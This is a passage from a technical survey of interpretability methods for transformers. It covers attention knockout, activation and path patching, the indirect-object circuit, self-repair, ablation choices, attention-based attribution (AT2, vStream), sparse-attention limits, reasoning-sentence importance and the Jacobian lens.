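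Probes can also miss information that a network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. They copied the middle-layer vector at a shape's position in a two-shape image to the same position in a one-shape image. The network then answered "two", although a probe read the count poorly from such vectors. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate at those positions, but replacing the vectors had no effect.

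The network produces its answer from a separate summary token. A probe could read the count from that token by the middle layers, but replacing the token changed the answer only when done in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to the token in the middle layers. If so, the network may overwrite the replacement with the correct count, and the lack of an effect in those layers doesn't prove that the token's contents are unused.

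### Cutting attention links

In a transformer, an experimenter can cut a specific link between two positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this to find out how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Their method, attention knockout, has four steps:

1. Choose a receiving position, such as the last token, and some source positions, such as those of "Beats Music".
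2. In every head of several neighbouring layers, set the match scores between them to minus infinity, so that the attention weights become zero.
3. Run the rest of the model normally and compare the probability of the right answer with its original value.
4. Repeat this for every group of neighbouring layers.

One experiment used GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), with about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. Blocking the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it in earlier layers from attending to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. The last token thus seems to receive information about the relation before it retrieves the answer.

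Geva and colleagues also asked where the facts about the subject come from. They translated the vector at the subject's last token into words and measured what share of the top 50 occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In GPT-2, setting the output of early feed-forward networks to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention heads reduced it by less than 30%. Early feed-forward networks apparently add many facts about the subject, and later attention heads extract the relevant one.

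Knockout can produce false positives because blocking a token rescales the other weights, as with token A in the three-token example. It can also produce false negatives when information has already moved elsewhere, as the postcode could in the bank's model. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers together to reduce these false negatives, but blocking more layers makes it harder to tell where the flow occurs.

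### Replacing activations

Activation patching changes the activations sent along a network's links but keeps the links themselves. An experimenter can insert an activation from the original input into a run on the contrast input and see whether this restores the right answer. They can also insert an activation from the contrast input into a run on the original input and see whether the network stops giving the right answer.

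These two experiments can give different results. Suppose two heads each output 1 on the original input and 0 on the contrast input, and the model gives the right answer if a later layer computes 1.

| What the later layer computes | Restore one head in the contrast run | Corrupt one head in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| The larger of the two outputs | Right answer returns | No effect |
| The smaller of the two outputs | No effect | Right answer is lost |

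Corrupting one head at a time misses flows that can replace each other, and restoring one at a time misses flows that only work together.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated earlier experiments on factual recall with 17 models and found that the results differed between models. They added noise to the subject of a prompt and then restored single components. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early feed-forward networks helped most, as in the earlier work, but in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a small DeepSeek model, restoring early attention layers helped most.

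Choe and colleagues then restored the model's state but kept one kind of component at its noisy values. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, keeping the early attention layers noisy made little difference, which seemed to contradict the first result. When they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero, attention again looked important. They conclude that keeping the layers noisy had not suppressed attention enough. Redundancy would give the same pattern, since a component can be enough to restore an answer without being necessary for it. The DeepSeek model is a further-trained version of the Qwen model, so the two are not independent cases.

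Restoring or corrupting a head changes everything that comes after it. Path patching isolates the effect of one head on another, such as the effect of head A on the query of head B:

1. Run the model on the original and contrast inputs and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original input again with A's output from the contrast input. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record the query that B would now compute.
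3. Run the original input once more, giving B the recorded query and letting everything after B respond normally.

If the answer changes, A affects it through B's query. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes path patching as a way to study how components affect each other, which ordinary patching can't isolate. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of paths, so researchers can state precisely which paths they think are responsible for a behaviour and test that claim.

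### Separating where a head looks from what it copies

Replacing a head's query, key and value separately shows whether a task depends on where the head attends or on what it copies. In the three-token example, replacing A's value vector (0, 0.1) with (0, −0.1) would leave the readout at 0.3. Replacing A's key so that its match score fell by 10 would raise the readout to 1.5.

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, studied sentence pairs such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available". The last word determines whether "he" is Paul or George. They hid the pronoun and had ALBERT, a relative of BERT, predict which name belonged there. They then swapped an attention head's query, key, value or whole output between the two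 sentences and measured how much this changed the model's preference between the names.

ALBERT uses the same head parameters in every layer, so the researchers could follow one head through the network. Of its 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer. Swapping the value vector at "successful" or "available" showed that two heads carried information from that word to other parts of the sentence, including the comma. Two other heads then carried information to the names. In the last layer, one head attended from the pronoun to one of the names, and swapping the keys at the names changed which name the model predicted. The value vectors therefore mattered early in this process, while the attention weights mattered at the end.

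As a control, Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped activations between sentences with synonyms such as "accessible" and "available", and found no significant effect. In another control, only the verb form ("weren't" or "wasn't") identified the pronoun, and the information took a more direct route from verb to pronoun. They warn that single swaps overcount heads that work together, since each appears to make its own contribution, and undercount heads that can replace each other.

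### A circuit for choosing the right name

The best-known use of path patching is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes the earlier prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets 79.7% of such prompts right. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John" before the softmax. Their contrast inputs were sentences with three different names, so no name appears twice.

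They worked backwards from the output. Path patching first showed which heads affected the logit difference directly, then which earlier heads affected those heads' queries, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record that the name has occurred before |
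| Induction heads | 4 | Record the same thing by another route, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry information about the repeated name to the last token and steer the name movers away from it |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to the same name but lower its score |
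| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name mainly when the regular name movers fail |

Only the name-moving heads carry the answer itself. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the sentence's subject) carry information about John, which affects the output mainly by changing the name movers' queries and therefore their attention weights. A high weight on "Mary" correctly shows what the name movers copy, but not why they select it. To select "Mary", the model needs information from tokens that the name movers attend to only weakly.

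Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference, their measure of faithfulness. They also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both, and minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to affect its performance. The results supported the circuit overall but revealed gaps in it.

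### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they removed all three name movers, the heads that supply most of the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started to copy "Mary" instead and the negative name movers weakened.

When part of a network is removed, other parts can compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, and it causes false negatives. Suppose the name movers add 3.0 to the logit difference, the backup heads add 0.5 and the negative heads subtract 1.0, for a total of 2.5. Without the name movers, the total would be −0.5 if nothing else changed. But if the backup heads then add 2.5 and the negative heads subtract only 0.1, the total is 2.4, and an experimenter would conclude that the name movers barely matter.

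In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training, so the compensation can't be an adaptation to such losses. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. One cause is that the model rescales its final vector to a standard size before computing the answer, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others.

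An experimenter can prevent self-repair by freezing other components, as Kamath and colleagues did with attention weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but this changes what the experiment measures. The name movers supply the answer in the intact model, but the model can also do the task without them. By the definition of focal flow, they would be incidental if the other heads can compensate and focal if they can't. A bank's auditor faces the same choice when a postcode and a street name both reveal where an applicant lives. Removing only the postcode might leave every decision the same, even if the model normally relies on it.

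### What to put in place of a removed flow

An experimenter who removes a head's output has to put something in its place. Besides zero and mean ablation, there is resample ablation, which inserts the head's output on another, randomly chosen input. In a simple network, the choice can decide whether a head appears to matter:

| Head's output | What later layers use | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
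| Always 5 | The output minus 5 | Changes the result | No effect | No effect |
| +1 or −1 equally often | The square of the output | Changes the result | Changes the result | No effect |
| +1 or −1 equally often | The sign of the output | Changes the result | Changes the result | Changes the result half the time |

The head that always outputs 5 carries no information about the input, so the effect of zero ablation is a false positive if the question is which information the task uses. Mean ablation is also misleading for the head whose output is squared, because it replaces the output with its average, 0, which the head never produces and later layers can't process correctly.

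Resample ablation avoids both errors because it inserts only outputs that the head actually produces. But when the sign does matter, half of the random replacements have the right sign by chance, so the method underestimates the effect. It also never detects anything that all the inputs share, such as the template in Bakalova and colleagues' prompts.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the scores of published circuits, including the one for indirect objects, changed considerably with the replacement values and with whether the experiment removed whole heads or single connections. A figure such as 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the method used to remove everything else.

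### Waking a dormant pathway

Information about one variable often occupies only part of an activation, so researchers sometimes patch a single direction and leave the rest unchanged. This can create an effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, even though it seems more precise than replacing the whole vector.

Suppose an activation has two entries, $(x, y)$. The first holds a variable M, which is −1 or +1, but no later layer uses it, so the output depends only on $y$, which is always 0 in normal operation. The activation is (−1, 0) on the original input and (1, 0) on the contrast input. Replacing the whole original vector with the contrast vector doesn't change the output, which is the correct result because the model doesn't use M.

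Now suppose the experimenter patches only the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \big[(2, 0) \cdot v\big]\, v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

where (2, 0) is the difference between the two activations. The output changes because $y$ is now 1, and it looks as if the experimenter has found the direction in which the model stores and uses M. In fact, the patch combined an entry that varies with M but has no effect with an entry that has an effect but never varies.

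Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an example of this false positive from the indirect-object task in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Optimisation had found a direction in a feed-forward layer that strongly changed the answer when they patched it. They then removed the part of that direction that could not affect later layers. Patching only the remainder should have worked as well, but most of the effect disappeared. In the two-entry example, the remainder is $y$, which is 0 on both inputs, so patching it alone does nothing.

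Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that it can also cover explanations researchers would intuitively accept, so a test based on it would reject some correct results. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The two groups agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how often dormant pathways mislead careful experiments, and about whether the proposed test would replace false positives with false negatives. Experimenters can reduce the risk of being misled by testing a direction on new inputs and by checking whether the model normally produces activations like the patched one. In the example, the model never normally produces (0, 1), which should make them suspicious.

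### More than one circuit

Even if every intervention works as intended, several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each step has two identical heads, either of which can perform it alone. Choosing one head per step gives $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different circuits. Each circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly and would fail if it lost any of its heads, but leaves out ten heads that are active in the full model.

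Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), where they trained small networks to compute logical functions such as XOR and listed all the possible circuits. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour. A single circuit could also have several interpretations that assigned different meanings to its components. It isn't clear how common this is in language models, where nobody can list all the possible circuits, but self-repair shows that those models also contain components that can replace each other.

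The algorithm a model uses for a task may be more stable than the set of attention heads that carry it out. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits for several tasks, including identifying indirect objects, through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads took on and lost roles as training continued, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same.

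Finding one faithful circuit shows that its flows are enough for the task under the chosen ablation, but flows outside it may also drive the task. If an auditor found a circuit that reproduced a bank's lending decisions without the postcode, another circuit that used the postcode might reproduce them just as well, and the model could be running both.

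## Using attention weights to predict what happens when inputs are removed

To find out which parts of a long document a model used, an experimenter has to run the model again for each part removed. Attention weights take almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. The 2019 dispute over whether they explain a model's output was partly about what counts as an explanation. It is easier to settle whether they predict the effect of removing an input, since anyone can remove it and check.

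### Learning which heads to trust

The simplest way to predict the effect of removing a piece of text is to average the attention it receives across all the model's heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that earlier tests found this average accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. One likely reason is that heads do different jobs, but the average gives them all equal weight. In 2024, Wu and colleagues identified *retrieval heads*, which copy information directly from the context, and Chuang and colleagues showed that some heads are more useful than others for detecting when a model makes things up.

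For example, a user asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a player's shortest field goal in a football report. The model answered 21 yards and listed his three field goals: 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three distances in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore give each head its own coefficient. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), scores a source $s_i$, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, as

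$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s_i)$$

Here $a_h(s_i)$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the response's tokens. The coefficient $\theta_h$ sets how much that head counts, and the sum runs over all heads in all layers. Suppose one head gives sentence A a weight of 0.9 and sentence B 0.1, while a second head gives them 0.2 and 0.5. With a plain average, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.30. But if only the second head's weights turn out to predict the effect of removing a sentence, the first head's coefficient goes to zero and B scores higher than A.

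AT2 learns the coefficients from removals. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers ran the model 32 times, removing each source with probability one half, and recorded how likely the model still was to produce its original response. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with these likelihoods. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but the same coefficients can then be used on any new text.

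Removing many sources at once reveals evidence that single removals miss. Suppose two sentences both state the answer, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 if it can see either sentence and 0.1 if it can see neither. Removing only one sentence doesn't change the probability. Random ablation also removes the other sentence half the time, and in those cases removing the first lowers the probability by 0.8. No additive scores can predict both results correctly. The best-fitting scores, 0.4 for each sentence, correctly predict a drop of 0.8 when both sentences are removed, but wrongly predict a drop of 0.4 when only one is. AT2 fits a transformed probability, so its numbers differ, but it has the same problem.

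### Testing the predictions

The *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, measures how well a set of scores predicts random ablations:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(v_j)\big\}_j,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in v_j} \tau_i\big\}_j\Big)$$

Here, $v_j$ is the set of sources that ablation $j$ leaves in place, $f(v_j)$ is the probability of the original response given those sources, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. For example, suppose three sources have scores of 5, 2 and 1. The scores sum to 7 if the first and second sources are kept, 6 if the first and third are kept, and 3 if the second and third are kept. If the measured probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sums put the top two ablations in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.5.

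The *top-k drop* is how much the log-probability of the response falls when the experimenter removes only the $k$ highest-scoring sources. A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both measures, with $k = 5$, on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini as the models summarised news articles and answered questions about documents. They also traced the final answers of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters back to its written reasoning and, where there was one, the document it had read. (Distilled means that developers trained this smaller model on the output of a larger one.) They compared AT2 with three alternatives:

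- average attention over all heads;
- the size of the gradient at each source;
- a separate additive model for every text, fitted to between 32 and 256 new ablations of that text.

AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradients. It did about as well as the separate models fitted to many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. The ranking held whether the sources were single tokens or whole sentences. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Scoring a new response with AT2 took less than half the time of one run of the model, while fitting separate models of similar quality took at least 32 runs.

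The comparison with gradients gives AT2 some advantage, because the researchers trained it on the same kind of ablation that they used for the test. In a more practical test, they used AT2 to choose which passages a model should see. They took questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs two passages, and mixed those passages with irrelevant ones. Discarding the passages that AT2 scored lowest improved the models' answers, and by more than discarding passages according to average attention or separate models with 32 ablations. The discarded passages had evidently made the answers somewhat worse, so they were focal for this task.

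These results show that, despite the poor correlations of 2019, attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of many removals. But ablations are needed to identify which heads to consult. The useful heads, those with large coefficients, were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread throughout the other two models.

### What the scores leave out

AT2 predicts only the effect of hiding a source from every head in every layer. Hiding a source also rescales the remaining attention weights, as with token A in the three-token example, so a source can get a high score without contributing any content. The scores apply to inputs and don't identify the internal flows that carried the information. A head may have a large coefficient because it attends to the same words as another head that does the copying.

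AT2 also scores a source using only the attention it receives directly from the response. If the bank's model relayed the postcode through the next line of the form, AT2 would tend to credit that line. No choice of coefficients could correct this unless some head still attended to the postcode when the model produced its decision. The good average results suggest that such cases either are uncommon in the test data or stay within one sentence, where they don't affect the sentence's score. But the average over hundreds of texts could still be good if AT2 made serious errors on a few. An auditor who suspects only the postcode can remove it and run the model once more, so AT2 is more useful when there are thousands of inputs to check.

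Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention weights can also reflect evidence for words the model doesn't write. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to evidence for both, so if it writes "cat", some of the attention behind that word went to the evidence for "dog".

### Images in written reasoning

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models that reason in writing about an image. Its method, vStream, first uses a separate vision network to group related image patches into regions, typically between 16 and 128. It then predicts how much each reasoning step depends on each region, again using a weighted sum over heads. The computation runs while the model writes, so a user can watch the scores change.

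They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, science, documents, code and general questions. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and results for the other three models were similar.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
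| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Random scores have an LDS of 0.31 rather than zero, probably because adding up positive scores counts how many regions remain, and a model that sees more of the image usually finds its original text more likely. Average attention is therefore only 0.09 better than chance. The top-5 drop shows the gap more clearly. A drop of 1.00 means that removing the five chosen regions cut the probability of the text to about 37% of its original value. Removing the regions chosen by average attention cut it to about 75%.

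vStream is about as accurate as the best slower methods and roughly a hundred times faster. Its coefficients transfer less well than AT2's did, however. When Kang and colleagues trained it on one kind of task and tested it on another, the LDS fell from between 0.70 and 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.65, and only training on a mixture restored it. How much a head's attention reveals thus depends partly on the task, even within one model.

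They also used the predicted scores to compare successful and failed reasoning. When the model answered wrongly, the regions it seemed to rely on changed more from step to step. A measure of this change, taken 30% of the way through the reasoning, distinguished failures from successes with an AUC of 0.69, meaning it would rank a random failure above a random success 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

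These effects are predicted, and when the model's reasoning failed, the predictions became less accurate after about a fifth of the text. The researchers had trained vStream only on examples that the model answered correctly, so some of the apparent wandering could be prediction error. Kang and colleagues reasonably treat the loss of accuracy as a second warning sign, but it also gives users less reason to trust the map when they want to know which inputs influenced a wrong answer.

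### How many tokens each head needs

AT2 estimates which sources matter to a response, whereas Mudarisov and colleagues studied how much of the attention a model can do without. As described earlier, they restricted every head to its $N$ most attended tokens and looked for the smallest $N$ that kept the loss within a chosen tolerance. The table gives their estimates of this $N$ for 1,024 tokens of web text, with the kept tokens at their original weights. For the last column, they ranked tokens by the length of each token's contribution instead of by attention weight.

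| Model | Loss within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% | Within 5%, ranked by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99 | 39 | 24 | 41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 33 | 21 | 31 |
| Gemma-7B | 283 | 226 | 206 | 227 |
| Gemma-2-9B | not measured | 12 | 7 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 191 | 85 | 59 | 60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61 | 18 | 10 | 17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
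| Mistral-Small-24B | 105 | 32 | 16 | 31 |

Eight of the nine models needed less than a tenth of the tokens at each head to stay within 5%. Llama-3-8B needed only 16 tokens per head, but its 1,024 heads together could still cover the whole text, because each head can use a different 16 and the selection changes at every position.

Including the value vectors made a clear difference only for Llama-2-7B. This is surprising because the same correction greatly changes a heatmap when there are attention sinks. The reason is probably that a sink takes up most of a head's attention but only one of the $N$ places, so wrongly keeping it has little effect.

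Gemma-7B stands out for needing 226 tokens, though Gemma-2-9B, a later model of similar size from the same developer, needed only 12. When the researchers restricted one layer of Gemma-7B at a time to 128 tokens per head, restricting the first layer raised the loss by 71%. Restricting one head in that layer raised it by 62%, on a smaller set of texts. In Qwen-2.5-7B, restricting any single layer they tested raised the loss by no more than 1.9%, even at 16 tokens. A single value of $N$ for the whole model has to be large enough for its most sensitive heads, so 226 is a poor description of what a typical head in Gemma-7B needs.

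Rescaling the remaining weights, which cut Gemma-7B's requirement to 7, also lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's from 33 to 15 and Mistral-7B's from 14 to 8. For example, suppose a head gives 1,000 tokens equal weights and copies the same vector from each. Keeping 100 tokens at their original weights shrinks the output to a tenth of its size, which may disrupt later layers. With rescaling, a single token reproduces the output exactly. The 900 deleted tokens held no information that the other 100 lacked, yet deleting them without rescaling would make them look focal.

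The weights alone also don't show how many tokens a model needs. In an exploratory test, Mudarisov and colleagues predicted $N$ for each of four models from measurements on the other three. Reusing the other models' $N$ gave predictions that were off by a typical factor of 3.4. A measure that combined the discarded content with the gradient of the loss was off by a factor of 1.7. With only four models, this is just a hint that the prediction has to account for the effect on the output.

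### The same fact in a longer text

Heads needed larger sets of tokens for longer texts. Mudarisov and colleagues extended the text from 256 to 2,048 tokens and measured the loss on the same final 128 tokens. At a tolerance of 5%, $N$ rose from 16 to 78 in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 10 to 57 in Llama-3-8B and from 76 to 504 in Gemma-7B. The text grew eightfold, so the share of tokens each head needed fell a little. The models also predicted the final tokens better with more text, which suggests that some of the added tokens were useful.

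The researchers held the useful information fixed by using questions that depend on one stated fact and have one of six rooms as the answer. They added up to about 4,000 tokens of unrelated background around the fact. The table shows how many tokens per head were enough to keep the average loss on the answer within 0.10 of its normal value, which allows the probability of the right answer to fall by about 10%.

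| Model | No background | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | Rescaled, no background | Rescaled, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 128 | 256 | 316 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma-7B | 64 | 256 | over 256 | 760 | 32 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 64 | 256 | over 256 | 8 | 16 |

The fact moved down the attention ranking as the background grew. On average across the four models, the fact's tokens kept 44% of their original attention, and the number of other tokens ranked above them rose 50-fold. But each individual background token became less likely to outrank the fact. In Llama-3-8B, the probability fell from 0.44 to 0.17.

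Simple arithmetic reconciles the two. If a fact takes up $K$ of a text's $L$ tokens, and each other token has a probability $p$ of outranking the fact's weakest token, then the number of tokens a head must keep to be sure of including the whole fact is on average

$$K + (L - K)\,p$$

With $K = 10$, 33 other tokens and $p = 0.44$, the result is about 25. With 3,600 other tokens and $p = 0.17$, it is 622. Attention can therefore distinguish the fact from each other token more reliably and still rank it below more of them. This calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because the measured probabilities are averages over all the tokens of the fact. They are also averages over every head, and most heads may play no part in finding the fact.

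With rescaling, the number of tokens required stayed at 32 in Gemma-7B and 16 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Much of the growth in Gemma-7B therefore came from having to preserve the size of each head's output, and the model could still use the fact from a short list of tokens. But this result depends on how much the loss is allowed to rise. With an allowed rise of 0.20, Gemma-7B's requirement with rescaling grew from 8 tokens to 32.

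Without the background, the unrestricted models had accuracies between 63% and 71%. Adding it lowered their accuracy too, by 10 to 23 percentage points, although the uncertainty range for Llama-3-8B includes no change. A small $N$ in a long text may therefore preserve a model's performance on questions that it often gets wrong.

For comparison, Mudarisov and colleagues selected tokens by position, keeping the first token and the most recent ones whatever their weights. With 2,000 or 4,000 tokens of background, neither Qwen-2.5-7B nor Mistral-7B stayed within the tolerance at any number of kept tokens they tested, up to 256. Keeping 64 or fewer tokens chosen by attention weight was enough for Qwen-2.5-7B, so its weights carry information about relevance that position alone does not.

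### Sentences in a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model writes much of its own input, because it reads its earlier sentences as it writes new ones. An experimenter can remove one of these sentences by hiding it and keeping everything the model wrote afterwards, or by going back to that point and letting the model write something else. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of both methods with attention weights.

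They studied a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average length of 144 sentences. Their resampling method works as follows:

1. Cut the solution just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
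2. Keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning.
3. Let the model continue another 100 times from just after the original sentence.
4. Measure how much the final answers differ between the two groups.

Under resampling, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as when the model reconsiders an earlier step. Calculations mattered most under an older method, which stops the model after each sentence, has it answer immediately and records how much the answers changed.

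The two rankings differ because an essential calculation can still be easy to replace. If the plan already determines what the model will calculate, the model can redo a lost calculation later. This resembles self-repair inside a network, except that the model repairs the loss by writing the calculation out again. Resampling measures whether a sentence changed the course of the reasoning, so it can give a low score to a step that the answer relies on.

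To compare this with attention, Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which they call *receiver heads*. They picked the 16 heads with the most uneven attention, counting only attention from sentences at least four places later. These heads attended most to sentences about planning, doubt and checking, and little to calculations. They correlated with each other only somewhat more than random heads did (0.60 on average, compared with 0.45 for random heads). Removing receiver heads reduced the model's accuracy more than removing random heads.

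The attention that a sentence received from receiver heads had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling. The relationship is probably real, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.30, but it is far too weak for attention to replace resampling. One possible reason is that the researchers chose receiver heads by the shape of their attention, whereas AT2 chooses heads by how well they predict the effects of removing inputs.

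The interventions' results didn't correlate much better with each other. In a third method, the researchers hid one sentence from all later tokens in every head and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. Across pairs of sentences, these effects correlated with those found by resampling at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. So a low correlation with resampling isn't by itself evidence against attention weights.

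One of their problems shows how the two methods can give different results. It asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates 20, from five base-16 digits at four bits each. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the first zero doesn't count. Suppose a later sentence repeats the 20. Hiding the first calculation then has little effect, because the model can still read the number in the later sentence. If the model instead rewrites its reasoning from the point before the calculation, it may notice the leading zero and never repeat the 20.

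Cohen-Wang and colleagues got AT2's good results on reasoning with the first kind of removal. They hid sentences while keeping the rest of the reasoning and the final response fixed. These results show that attention can predict how much a finished answer depends on text the model can still see, but they don't show that it can predict what the model would have concluded if it had never written a given sentence.

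## Internal representations that a language model can report and reason with

A model's written reasoning can leave out intermediate results. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, but it can do this without writing the word. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that such unwritten results belong to a small set of internal representations that a model can name when asked and use for many purposes. A much larger amount of automatic processing, such as tracking grammar or line length, happens outside this set.

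Information can drive a task without being in the small set of representations that a language model can report and reason with, and some of what is in that set can be irrelevant to the task.

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, took the idea from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the brain. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to Bernard Baars. The theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. Someone who is conscious of a smell can therefore describe it, keep it in mind, or use it to decide whether milk is still good. The workspace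 holds little at a time, so contents compete for entry, and the brain handles the rest automatically. Gurnee and colleagues test whether language models contain something with these functions, and take no position on whether the models experience anything.

### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words, so the researchers looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

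Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at later ones. A table of numbers called a Jacobian describes the shift, as long as the change is small. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector rises when one number at layer $\ell$ rises. Attribution patching uses rates of this kind for a single prompt, whereas the Jacobian lens averages them:

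$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h$ is the residual-stream vector. The average runs over all starting positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from there onwards, and 1,000 prompts similar to the text that models train on. This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's own final steps:

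$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The function "norm" rescales the vector. $W_U$ is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores form the readout. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to a middle layer, as if later layers didn't change how the model represents a word.

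Averaging determines what the lens can detect. The table gives invented values for how much a small push in each of two directions raises the score of "spider".

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Direction B | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

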